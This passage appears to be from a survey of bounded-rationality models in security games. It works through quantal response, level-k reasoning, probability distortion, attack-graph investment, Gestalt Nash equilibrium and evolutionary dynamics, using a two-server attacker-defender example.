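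Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by ruling out errors of this kind. They require that players choose every option with positive probability, and that this probability change smoothly with payoffs and rise with the option's own payoff. They also require players to choose better options more often than worse ones, which the attacker in the example does not do. Nearly all applications assume that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, which is enough to meet this last requirement.

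In some games, these requirements rule out most combinations of probabilities. They leave only a sixth in one version of the heads-or-tails game. In the two-server example, the attacker can hit A more than half the time only if p is below 0.8, and the defender can cover A more than half the time only if q is above 0.2. So either p is between 0.5 and 0.8 and q is at least 0.5, or p is at least 0.8 and q is between 0.2 and 0.5. These ranges cover 21% of the possible combinations. If defenders covered A 90% of the time while attackers hit it 70% of the time, no precision could account for the data. If both sides follow the logit formula with the same precision, only points on a single curve remain, including those in the table above.

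The reply works, but some tests of the restricted theory are still weak. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the theory allows any rate of cooperation below 50%. Haile and colleagues never denied that restricting the errors makes the theory testable, and they recommend checking how it performs when payoffs change across related games. The theory can fail a test. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) reports that pooled laboratory data reject it, although the individual data for more than half of the participants do not.

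To get exact numbers, an analyst also has to trust the logit formula and the value of its precision, λ. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. If the two servers were worth 8 and 2, the solution at λ = 1 would therefore be p = 0.85 instead of 0.81. Goeree and colleagues warn that a precision that predicts well in one experiment may not do so in another with different people and payments. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by predicting a set of outcomes instead of a single point.

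### Committing against an error-prone attacker

In security applications, often only the attacker makes errors. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, assume that the defender uses a computer to find the best strategy and commits to it. The attacker sees the coverage probabilities and responds according to the logit formula. They add no noise to the defender's choice because, when the attacker can observe the strategy, noise could only hurt the defender.

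With λ = 1, the attacker in the two-server example hits A with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(5p − 4)), and the defender chooses p to minimise the expected loss. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.8, as before. Raising p further lowers the loss at first, because attacks on A succeed less often and the attacker shifts only gradually to B. The best commitment is p of about 0.93, where q is about 0.34 and the loss about 0.71. Covering A all the time would reduce q to 0.27 but increase the loss to 0.73, because too many attacks would move from A to the undefended B. A perfectly rational attacker facing the commitment of 0.93 would always hit B and gain 0.93 on average.

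With many targets, the problem can have several local optima, solutions that are better than any similar one but not necessarily the best overall. Yang and colleagues therefore run a search from many random starting points and keep the best result.

The logit formula determines how noisy the attacker is, but the attacker still ranks targets by expected payoff. Yang and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the target with the least cover, because people may find the safest attack especially attractive. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further and replaced the expected payoff altogether. In their model, subjective utility quantal response, the attacker gives each target a score of

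w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and these scores take the place of λu(i) in the logit formula. An expected payoff multiplies probabilities by rewards and penalties, whereas this score simply adds them up. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of this kind.

They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people in games with eight targets and three guards, and obtained −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Increasing a target's coverage by ten percentage points deters attackers as much as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. The model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 separate games, compared with 8 for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the score did not improve the fit.

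These weights come from a larger game, but applying them to the two servers shows how much the scoring rule matters. At p = 0.8, A scores −6.40 and B scores −1.60, so the attacker hits A less than 1% of the time, while a plain logit attacker would hit it half the time. Because the scoring attacker is so wary of cover, the defender can move some of it to B. The best commitment falls from p = 0.8 to about 0.69, with an expected loss of 0.73, whereas plain quantal response raised it to 0.93. A defender who knows only that attackers make mistakes therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower p.

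### Levels of reasoning

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make errors but have accurate beliefs about how often others err. This is a strong assumption to make about people who have trouble choosing the better of two servers. In level-k models, players instead respond optimally to beliefs that may be inaccurate because they come from only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on.

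In the two-server example, a level-1 defender expects random attacks and covers the more valuable server, A. A level-1 attacker expects random coverage and attacks A. A level-2 attacker expects the defender to cover A, so it attacks B. A level-3 defender anticipates this and covers B.

| Level | Defender covers | Attacker hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A or B at random | A or B at random |
| 1 | A | A |
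| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | A |

The choices keep switching in the same order, and further thinking never leads to the 80% and 20% of Nash equilibrium. A higher level does not guarantee a better result either. A level-3 defender outguesses a level-2 attacker but loses 4 to a level-1 attacker, whom a level-2 defender would have stopped. The advice depends entirely on the opponent's level, and misjudging that level by one or two steps can reverse it.

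Cognitive hierarchy models, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, are less erratic. Each player expects opponents from all the lower levels, not just the next one down. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. If the average level is 2, about 14% of players are at level 0, 27% at level 1, 27% at level 2 and the rest higher. Every defender above level 0 then covers A, because each expects at least a third of attacks to go there, which is above the 20% at which covering B would become worthwhile. Level-1 attackers attack A, and all higher levels attack B.

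Across the whole population, p is about 0.93, q is about 0.34 and the expected loss is about 0.71. These figures nearly match those for the defender who commits against a logit attacker, but only by coincidence. The defenders here do well because many attackers underestimate them.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, combines the two approaches in a model where precision differs from one player to another. In one version, players systematically underestimate how precise the others are. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this version.

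Levels of reasoning matter most when neither side can see what the other will do. Yang and colleagues don't use them for Stackelberg games, because an attacker who can see the coverage probabilities doesn't need to guess how the defender reasons.

### Distorted probabilities

An attacker may know the exact odds and still not feel them accurately. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Security researchers often describe this with a function that Drazen Prelec published in 1998. A true probability r feels like

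w(r) = exp(−(−ln r)^α),

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. At α = 1, people perceive probabilities correctly, and smaller values mean more distortion. At α = 0.5, a probability of 0.01 feels like about 0.12, and one of 0.90 feels like about 0.72. Whatever the value of α, a probability of about 0.37 feels exactly right.

Suppose the attacker in the two-server example has α = 0.5 and does not distort the payoffs. At p = 0.8, an attack on A has a 20% chance of success, which feels like 28%, and an attack on B has an 80% chance, which feels like 62%. The attacker therefore values A at 1.12 and B at 0.62, although both have an expected value of 0.8. The attacker prefers A until p passes about 0.934. A defender who knew this could set p = 0.93 and attract every attack to A, with an expected loss of 0.28. But at p = 0.94 the attacker would switch to B, and the expected loss would jump to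 0.94.

Such a sudden jump isn't realistic, so Yang and colleagues also consider an attacker who may settle for any target that looks almost as good as the best one. They use a different probability curve of similar shape and, following prospect theory, assume that the attacker weighs a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. That ratio makes no difference here, because an attacker who finds the server covered gets 0, which isn't a loss.

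The direction in which people distort probabilities is uncertain. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that people weigh probabilities unevenly, but not in the pattern prospect theory predicts.

### How biased defenders spend on attack graphs

Defenders misjudge probabilities too. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies how this affects the way defenders divide a budget across a network. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder can take from one machine to the next. To reach a target, the intruder must succeed at every step of a route, and takes the route most likely to succeed.

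In the basic version, a defender who spends x on a step reduces the attacker's chance of getting through it to e^(−x). The attacker's chance of completing a route therefore depends only on the total spending along it. But a defender who distorts probabilities according to Prelec's function perceives e^(−x) as e^(−x^α). When α is below 1, the first small amount spent on an unprotected step seems to reduce the attacker's chance a lot, and further spending there seems to reduce it less.

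One example network has an entry step, then a fork into two parallel routes of two steps each, and then a final step to the target. An accurate defender with a budget of 6 spends it all on the entry step, the final step or both, because every intruder has to pass through them. The attack then succeeds with probability e^(−6), or 0.25%. A biased defender with α = 0.5 spends 2 on each of the entry and final steps and 0.5 on each of the four parallel steps, believing this is the safest plan. Any one intruder uses only two of the parallel steps, so each route has a total of only 5, and the attack succeeds with probability e^(−5), or 0.67%, about 2.7 times the probability under the accurate defender's plan.

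Abdallah and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single defender with one valuable target. An optimal plan for the accurate defender is to split the budget equally across a minimum cut, the smallest set of steps that together block every route. If the cut has N steps, the graph also has N routes that share no steps, so under any plan at least one of these routes gets no more than 1/N of the budget. Splitting the budget equally across the cut gives every route at least that share.

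A biased defender won't stick to the minimum cut if a larger, entirely separate set of steps also blocks every route. At α = 0.5, moving 0.01 to a step with no money feels like adding 0.1, while taking it from a step that has 3 feels like losing only 0.003. The critical steps therefore get too little money and the wider parts of the network too much. In a simple chain, spreading the money does no harm because the intruder has to pass every step. A biased defender also sees only one plan as best, whereas an accurate defender often has several equally good ones.

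Defenders may spread their money for reasons other than probability distortion. In *Morshed*, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) found that most of 145 students spent something on a step where even a defender with distorted probabilities should spend nothing. The researchers added a minimum amount for every step to their model.

Abdallah and colleagues prove that when several defenders each protect different assets, a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies exists for any mixture of accurate and biased players. Their proof requires that spending smoothly reduces an attack's chance of success, and that each extra unit reduces it by no greater a proportion than the unit before. Each defender's perceived loss is then a convex function of their own spending, and a standard existence theorem applies.

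The game may have more than one equilibrium. In an example with two biased defenders who have budgets of 16 and 12, attacks on their assets succeed with probabilities e^(−8) and e^(−12) in one equilibrium, and e^(−10) and about e^(−11.3) in another. Each defender prefers a different equilibrium. The total loss is lower in the second, but the model does not ensure that the defenders will reach it.

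Abdallah and colleagues also compare the total loss in the worst equilibrium with the lowest loss that a planner with accurate perceptions could achieve with the same budget. The ratio is at most e raised to the power of the total budget, or about 20 for a budget of 3, and no smaller bound holds for every network. The example that comes closest to the bound is a long chain in which each defender protects only the step leading to their own asset, although everyone would be safer if they pooled their money at the entrance. Accurate defenders can get stuck in the same equilibrium, so bias is not the only cause of the inefficiency.

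A defender's bias can even help other defenders. In another example, a defender with a budget of 5 has an asset that lies on the path to the asset of a second defender, whose budget is 20. If both judge probabilities accurately, the richer defender spends everything on the last step, which does nothing for the neighbour, and their combined expected loss is 16.42. If the richer defender has α = 0.6, it spends some of its budget on earlier steps, which protects both assets. Its own asset is less safe than it would be without the bias, but the combined loss falls to 1.13.

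## Gestalt Nash equilibrium: defenders with limited attention

The biased defenders in the attack-graph model misjudge probabilities, but they know how much every other defender spends. Few people in a large network could track that. A household with a smart meter, cameras and a connected lock exchanges data with many others, and its risk depends partly on how well those others secure their devices. Gestalt Nash equilibrium predicts how much defenders with limited attention invest in security and whom each one watches.

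### Two concepts with one name

Researchers have used the name for two different ideas, and only the later one involves limited attention. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) studies devices that take commands from a cloud service, such as a self-driving car that receives steering instructions. An attacker can seize the cloud without the defender noticing. The car can follow the cloud's commands or use its own controls, which are usually less capable.

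Two games take place at once. In one, called FlipIt, the attacker and the cloud's defender each decide how often to spend resources on taking control of the cloud, and each gains in proportion to the time they control it. In the other, whoever controls the cloud sends the car a command. The car doesn't know who sent it. It classes the command as high-risk if it differs a lot from what the car's own controls would do, and then decides whether to trust it.

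Each game supplies an input to the other. The car uses the share of time the attacker controls the cloud to judge how likely a command is to be malicious. The car's willingness to trust commands determines how much control of the cloud is worth, and therefore how often each side spends resources to take it. In a gestalt equilibrium, the solution of each game produces the input used in the other. A gestalt is a whole that has several parts but differs from their combination.

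Suppose a move costs both sides the same, and controlling the cloud is worth 8 to the defender and V to the attacker, where V is at most 8. In the FlipIt equilibrium, the attacker controls the cloud V/16 of the time. Let V be 4 if the car trusts high-risk commands and 2 if it trusts only low-risk ones. Suppose also that the car trusts high-risk commands as long as the attacker controls the cloud less than 30% of the time. The solutions are consistent when the car trusts high-risk commands, because V is then 4 and the attacker controls the cloud 25% of the time, which is below the 30% limit.

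If the car's limit is 20%, neither trusting nor refusing high-risk commands is stable. If the car trusts them, the attacker holds the cloud 25% of the time, which is above the limit, so the car should refuse them. If the car refuses them, the attacker's share falls to 12.5%, and the car should trust them again. An equilibrium would require some suitable randomisation at the border between the two cases.

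Pawlick and colleagues left open when an equilibrium exists. In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick, Chen and Zhu (2018) proved that one exists under certain assumptions for a larger system with several cloud services, and used the full name "Gestalt Nash equilibrium". The players in both models may not know who controls the cloud, but they still optimise fully, so this first concept does not limit their rationality.

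Several later works keep the first meaning. *Control Challenges for Resilient Control Systems* (2020) applies it to the same kind of cloud-connected devices. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) extends it to teams of cooperating AI agents, built on large language models, whose work attackers try to disrupt.

Juntao Chen and Quanyan Zhu gave the name its second meaning in a 2018 conference paper and developed the idea in full in *Interdependent Strategic Security Risk Management with Bounded Rationality in the Internet of Things* (2019). Their equilibrium also joins two problems, in this case how much to invest in security and whom to watch.

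### How inattention reduces investment

The players in Chen and Zhu's main examples are households in a community of connected homes. Household i invests an amount x_i, in thousands of dollars, in measures such as configuring its network safely and keeping its software up to date. It tries to minimise the cost

½c_i x_i² − r_i x_i − Σ a_ij x_i x_j,

where the sum runs over its neighbours j. The first term is the price of the effort, which rises more steeply the more the household invests. The second is the resulting reduction in risk, with a return of r_i per unit. The third is the benefit from neighbours, and a_ij measures how strongly neighbour j influences household i. This term multiplies the two investments together, so a neighbour's investment makes the household's own investment more worthwhile.

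A household with limited attention does not see all of its neighbours' investments. It pays neighbour j an amount of attention m_ij between 0 and 1, and perceives that neighbour's investment as m_ij x_j. At m_ij = 1 the household sees the true amount, and at 0 it behaves as if the neighbour invested nothing. Chen and Zhu suggest that values in between could stand for how far the household trusts what it sees, or how often it looks. The household's best response to what it perceives is

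x_i = (r_i + Σ m_ij a_ij x_j)/c_i.

Every neighbour it overlooks therefore lowers its investment.

In one of their examples, ten identical households each have an own-cost coefficient c of 20, a return r of 25 and an influence a of 1 on every other household. Each has an attention budget of 3, which means that its nine attention values add up to 3. If they all invest the same amount x, then

x = (25 + 3x)/20, so x = 25/17 ≈ 1.47.

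Each household invests about $1,470. It would invest about $2,270 (25/11 thousand dollars) with full attention to all nine neighbours, and $1,250 (25/20 thousand dollars) with no attention to them.

Chen and Zhu measure the harm with what they call the risk of bounded perception. This is the extra cost a household bears because of its own inattention, with the other households' investments held fixed. Let S be the total influence of its neighbours, Σ a_ij x_j, and let s be the part it notices, Σ m_ij a_ij x_j. The household invests (r + s)/c when (r + S)/c would be best, so it falls short by (S − s)/c. Because its cost is a quadratic function of its investment, this mistake costs it

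(S − s)²/(2c).

In the ten-household example, each household overlooks the equivalent of six neighbours who invest 1.47 each, so S − s is 8.82 and the loss is about 1.95.

That figure leaves out most of the loss. When all ten households invest the same amount x, each has a cost of x² − 25x, which is negative when the benefits of investing outweigh the effort. The cost is −34.6 with limited attention and −51.7 with full attention, a difference of about 17. A household that switched to full attention on its own would gain only 1.95. The rest of the gap arises because its neighbours also invest too little, partly since each overlooks the other households. Even full attention would not produce the best result for the community, because no household takes account of the benefit to its neighbours.

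### Choosing whom to watch

Attention is also a choice in this model. Chen and Zhu take the idea of sparsity from Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*. If each unit of attention costs κ, a household chooses its attention values to minimise

(S − s)²/(2c) + κ Σ m_ij.

Alternatively, it has a fixed attention budget and minimises the first term alone. Chen and Zhu treat the two versions as equivalent, because a suitable penalty per unit of attention leads to the same choices as any given budget. In the ten-household example, a penalty of about 0.65 makes each household use three units of attention. The result is sensitive to this penalty, and above about 0.70 no household watches any other.

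Chen and Zhu write the attention problem with a matrix that has one entry for every pair of neighbours. For household i, the entry for neighbours j and k is

(a_ij x_j)(a_ik x_k)/c_i.

Each entry is the product of one number for j and one for k, divided by a constant. The rows are therefore multiples of one another, which means the matrix has rank one. Neighbours affect the household only through the total s, and each unit of attention to neighbour j adds a_ij x_j to s.

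The household therefore ranks its neighbours by influence times investment and gives full attention to each in turn, starting with the highest, until its budget runs out. If attention instead carries a penalty of κ per unit, the household stops when the next unit would save less than κ. Another unit of attention to neighbour j saves a_ij x_j (S − s)/c, which shrinks as the household notices more.

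Under this rule, the model predicts how much the ten identical households invest but not which neighbours each one watches. In Chen and Zhu's solution, each household divides its attention equally, giving each neighbour one third of a unit. But all nine neighbours have the same influence and invest the same amount, so any division of the attention budget gives s = 3x. Each household could watch three neighbours closely and ignore the other six, and investment would still be 1.47.

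The rule also makes the computation much easier than Chen and Zhu suggest. They warn that the attention problem can be NP-hard if the matrix is not definite, and they design an algorithm for that case. It repeatedly moves the attention values a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, subtracts a penalty for attention, and limits the results to between 0 and 1. They test it on random matrices that are not definite, which the model can never produce because its quadratic term is always a square divided by a positive number. In one test, the algorithm assigned full attention to two neighbours and partial attention to three others. In the model, a household has no reason to give partial attention to more than one neighbour unless several tie in the ranking.

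### Which households attract attention

The ranking matters more when households differ. Chen and Zhu consider a community of 15 households, five with a return of 40 and ten with a return of 25, and keep the other numbers the same. Their method for finding the equilibrium first holds attention fixed and lets households respond to each other's investments until these settle. Each household then reconsiders whom to watch, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

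If no household watches any other at first, members of the high-return group invest 2.00 and members of the other group invest 1.25. All households then watch the high-return group because its members invest more. Investments rise to 2.30 and 1.55, then settle at 2.35 and 1.60 after a few more rounds. The high-return group still invests more, so no household wants to watch anyone else and the process stops.

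The table compares this result with those for other amounts of attention. Investments are in thousands of dollars.

| Households | No attention | Budget of 3 | Budget of 8 | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical, return 25 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| Five of 15, return 40 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 5.48 |
| Ten of 15, return 25 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2.38 | 4.76 |

Limited attention has a larger effect in the bigger community, where each household has 14 neighbours. When everyone notices everyone, a household that invests more encourages the 14 others to invest more, which in turn encourages the first household to increase its investment again.

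Chen and Zhu call the pattern with a budget of 3 "the emergence of partisanship". The label is misleading, because partisans would favour their own side. Here, households in both groups watch the high-return households, and the low-return households ignore each other.

With a budget of 8, each household has attention left over after covering the high-return households. A high-return household can give full attention to the other four in its group and divide the remaining four units among the ten low-return households. A low-return household gives full attention to all five high-return households and has three units left for its own group. Chen and Zhu call this "filling the inattention". It follows from the ranking because no neighbour can receive more than one unit.

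A third pattern, the attraction of the mighty, appears in a community of ten households that all differ. Their returns rise from 17 for household 1 to 35 for household 10, their own-cost coefficients vary between about 17 and 23, and each has an attention budget of 3. Household 10 invests most, at 2.20, followed by household 9 at 1.82, household 5 at 1.79 and household 6 at 1.71. The other households therefore all watch households 10, 9 and 5, while each of these three watches the other two and household 6.

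Whether a household is mighty depends on its cost of investing as well as its return. Household 5 has a return of only 25, compared with 31 for household 8, but it invests more because investing costs it less.

Chen and Zhu suggest using the model to identify the critical households in a community, and households can differ greatly in their influence. If household 10 invests an extra $500, the other nine respond by adding about $220 in total, before any further rounds of reaction. The others don't respond to the same investment by household 1, because that household still ranks too low for them to notice.

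When households have attention budgets, the equilibrium investments are also unique. Chen and Zhu assume that each household's own-cost coefficient is larger than the sum of its neighbours' influences, and prove that investments then converge to a single solution for any fixed pattern of attention. The same assumption guarantees uniqueness when households choose whom to watch. If there were two different sets of equilibrium investments, they would differ most for some household, by an amount d. The largest influence that household can notice within its budget would differ between them by at most d times the sum of its neighbours' influences. After dividing by its own-cost coefficient, its best responses would differ by less than d. This is a contradiction, because in equilibrium its investments are its best responses. Several patterns of attention can still support the same investments if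 there are ties in whom to watch.

### Does the definition work?

Chen and Zhu's formal definition of the equilibrium has a flaw. It requires that no household can lower its perceived cost by changing its investment and attention together, but it includes no penalty for attention in that cost and sets no attention budget. Noticing more of a neighbour's investment always makes a household's situation look better, so every household would choose full attention. In the ten-household example, the literal definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, with investments of 2.27.

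Adding the attention budget to the definition solves the problem, but adding a price for attention does not, as long as households try to lower their perceived cost. In the ten-household example, another unit of attention would then seem to save 1.47 × 1.47, or about 2.16, far more than its price of 0.65. Households would in effect be paying to lower their perceived cost rather than their actual loss. A definition that works for both versions must require that each household's investment is a best response given its attention, and that its attention minimises its actual loss, plus any price of attention, given everyone's investments. Chen and Zhu's algorithm looks for a solution of this kind.

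Even a better definition faces another form of the regress objection, because a household has to know a great deal about the neighbours it ignores. To rank them, it must know how much each one invests, which is what limited attention is supposed to prevent. If attention carries a penalty, the household also needs to know S, the total influence of its neighbours. But if it knew S, it could calculate its best investment directly and would not need to watch anybody.

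Rough knowledge may be enough, though. In the community with two groups, a household only needs to know which neighbours have more to protect. In the community where all the households differ, it is hard to tell whether household 5 or household 6 invests more, but if household 1 watched 6 instead of 5, its loss from inattention would rise only from about 1.77 to 1.80. This argument works better for a budget than for a price, because a budget requires only a ranking.

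### Why inattention need not mean too little security

The prediction that inattentive households invest too little depends on what those households assume about the neighbours they ignore. People in Gabaix's model rely on a default picture of the world. In Chen and Zhu's model, the default is that an ignored neighbour invests nothing, which is a strange belief for a household that itself invests in security.

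Suppose instead that the ten identical households assume that unwatched neighbours invest d. Each household notices three units' worth of actual investment and fills in the other six with d, so

x = (25 + 3x + 6d)/20, which gives x = (25 + 6d)/17.

At d = 0, this is the original 1.47. If households guess correctly that their neighbours invest 2.27, they invest 2.27 too, and limited attention does no harm. If they overestimate their neighbours' investment at 3, they invest 2.53, more than they would with full attention.

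The sign of the third term in the cost function matters just as much. In the model, a neighbour's investment gives a household more reason to invest, but people sometimes rely on others to deal with a threat, as the administrators in the earlier volunteering example do. If the influence had the same size but the opposite sign, overlooking the neighbours would increase investment, from 25/29 (about 0.86) for a household with full attention to 25/23 (about 1.09) for one with a budget of 3.

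### What the model leaves out

Chen and Zhu's model has no attacker who makes choices, so it cannot be used to calculate q or choose p in the two-server example. Its returns and influences describe the threat, and they stay the same however much the households invest. In the two-server example, raising p makes server A less attractive and pushes the attacker towards B. If an intruder likewise moved on from well-protected homes, one household's investment could endanger another, whereas in Chen and Zhu's model it can only help.

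The game also has only one stage, whereas Hammar models long-running intrusions with Berk-Nash equilibrium. Like the players in Hammar's model, an inattentive household acts on wrong beliefs, but it chooses those beliefs by taking the true investments into account.

The evidence for the attention model consists of simulations. Chen and Zhu write that partisanship and the attraction of the mighty match real-life observations, but their case studies use parameters they chose themselves and contain no data on what people watch or how much they invest. The simulations show what follows from the model's assumptions but cannot show that real households behave this way. Chen and Zhu leave the parameter that penalizes attention for others to fit to experiments.

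The ranking rule makes a prediction that an experiment could test. In the community where all the households differ, household 8 invests 1.60 and nobody watches it. It could raise its investment to 1.70 and no other household would react. If it overtook household 5, which invests 1.79, most of the others would start watching it and respond to any further increase. An experimenter could gradually raise one participant's visible spending and see whether the others begin to respond suddenly, as the rule predicts, or a little more with each increase.

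## Evolutionary equilibrium: attackers and defenders who adapt

The inattentive households in Chen and Zhu's model still need to know a lot about their neighbours. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. Its players act from instinct, habit or imitation, without having to calculate a best response or know the other side's payoffs, and strategies that do well become more common. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that theorists usually define rational players by what they don't do. For example, a rational player never chooses an option that is always worse than another. A theory of bounded rationality has to state what players do, including what they remember, how they find new strategies and when they switch.

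### Strategies that resist invasion

Evolutionary equilibrium began as a theory of animal conflict. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species seldom seriously injure each other when they fight over mates or territory. Biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual animal.

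In the standard textbook example, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a "dove" retreats if its opponent attacks. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get 1 each on average. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each gets −1 on average. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. Hawks earn more than doves when h is below 0.5 and less when it is above, so the population settles at h = 0.5.

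An evolutionarily stable strategy, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define it in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, is one such that no mutant strategy can do better if all members of the population adopt it. The usual formal definition writes E(S, T) for the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S), or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

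Under the first condition, the mutant does worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself. The second condition applies when the two do equally well, and requires the mutant to do worse against other mutants than the common strategy does. Playing hawk half the time is stable because of the second condition. Every strategy earns the same against it, but against a mutant that plays hawk with probability t, it earns 2(t − 0.5)² more than the mutant does.

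### From reproduction to imitation

The definition doesn't describe how a population changes. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied an equation for that in 1978. If a share x_i of the population uses strategy i, which earns f_i on average, and the whole population earns f̄ on average, then

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. With only two strategies, the share x of the first changes at the rate x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the expected payoffs of the first and second strategies.

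In biology, payoffs are numbers of offspring, but imitation can lead to the same equation. Suppose many organisations each own a server A and a server B, and a share p of them cover A. From time to time, an organisation compares its results with those of another picked at random. If the other is doing better, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The comparison matters only if their strategies differ, and the chance of that is proportional to p(1 − p). The net flow towards covering A is therefore proportional to p(1 − p) times the advantage of covering A.

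Players who never reason about the game may still end up playing the strategies that perfect reasoners would choose. According to the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory, which Szabó and Fáth describe, stable rest points are Nash equilibria under a wide range of rules for how players adapt. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable rest point exists.

### Why the two-server example never settles

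Let a second population consist of attackers, a share q of whom hit A. Covering A instead of B saves a defender 5q − 1 on average, and hitting A instead of B earns an attacker an extra 4 − 5p. The replicator equations are therefore

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 1)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4 − 5p).

Both rates are zero at the Nash equilibrium, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. To find out whether play returns there after a small disturbance, write x for p − 0.8 and y for q − 0.2. Near the equilibrium, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both about 0.16, so

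dx/dt = 0.8y and dy/dt = −0.8x.

The eigenvalues of this system are 0.8i and −0.8i. Disturbances from the equilibrium would shrink if the real parts were negative and grow if they were positive. Here the real parts are zero, and play circles the equilibrium about once every 7.9 units of time.

Larger disturbances also lead to closed loops, because the equations keep the quantity p⁴(1 − p)q(1 − q)⁴ constant. If both populations start evenly split between the servers, the defenders chase the attackers from A to B and back. Over each loop, p swings between 37% and 99%, q between 1% and 63%, and the expected loss between about 0.54 and 1.25.

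The averages nevertheless match the Nash equilibrium exactly. Under the replicator equation, ln(p/(1 − p)) changes at the rate 5q − 1. Since p returns to its starting value after each loop, 5q − 1 averages zero and q averages 0.2. By the same argument, p averages 0.8, and the loss also averages 0.8. An analyst who pooled years of data could conclude that both sides were playing the equilibrium, but an attacker who noticed the cycle could hit A when p was 37% and gain about 2.5.

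### Selten's result and "stable" defences

The hawks and doves settle at a mixture because hawks meet other hawks, so hawks do worse as they become more common. Defenders in the two-server example meet only attackers, so this effect is absent. Selten showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, journal publication 1980) that in a game with distinct roles, such as owner and intruder or defender and attacker, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable. In a strict equilibrium, any player who changed strategy alone would do worse.

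Geritz (2011) gives a short proof. Suppose, for example, that an equilibrium isn't strict because defenders have a second choice that is just as good. A mutant makes that choice when it defends and behaves like everyone else when it attacks. It earns as much as everyone else against the common strategy. It also does no worse against other mutants, because mutant defenders still face attackers who behave normally. Neither condition in the definition rules it out. Players mix only between equally good options, so a mixed equilibrium is never strict.

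The two-server example has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and therefore no evolutionarily stable strategy. If some defenders start covering A 90% of the time while q is 0.2, they still lose 0.8 on average, the same as the others, so nothing pushes them back to 80%. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends the result from single equilibria to sets of them. The extension doesn't help here, because such a set would have to include every best response to its members. Every p is a best response to q = 0.2, but only p = 0.8 belongs to an equilibrium.

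Selten's result is a useful check on papers that recommend an "evolutionarily stable" defence. If the recommended defence is pure, the analyst could have found it by looking for strict Nash equilibria, without evolutionary theory. If it is mixed, its stability must come from something outside the basic model, such as attackers' effects on each other.

Yang, Gao and Zhang (2021) include such an effect in *Multi-Player Evolutionary Game of Network Attack and Defense Based on System Dynamics*. Their attackers share the value of the information they steal, and penalties are higher when several attack at once. Such crowding can stop the cycle. In the two-server example, if the advantage of hitting A fell from 4 − 5p to 4 − 5p − (q − 0.2), the eigenvalues would have a real part of −0.08 and play would slowly spiral into the equilibrium. A defender relying on this stability would need evidence that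 attackers reduce each other's payoffs.

The same paper counts a system as stable if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. The original two-server cycle would pass that test, although play never settles. When the real part is exactly zero, the eigenvalues don't show whether a disturbance will die out.

### How noise can end the cycle

Suppose a few players experiment at random, which adds 0.1(0.5 − p) to the first replicator equation and 0.1(0.5 − q) to the second. The eigenvalues now have a real part of about −0.21, so play spirals in to p = 0.83 and q = 0.25. Experimentation pulls both populations towards an even split, which dampens each swing but also moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium.

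Another kind of noise comes from the logit formula. Suppose players revise their choices about once per unit of time and follow that formula when they do. Then

dp/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1))) − p

dq/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4 − 5p))) − q.

The rest point is the quantal response equilibrium. The eigenvalues there have real part −1 for every value of the precision λ, so play always spirals toward this equilibrium.

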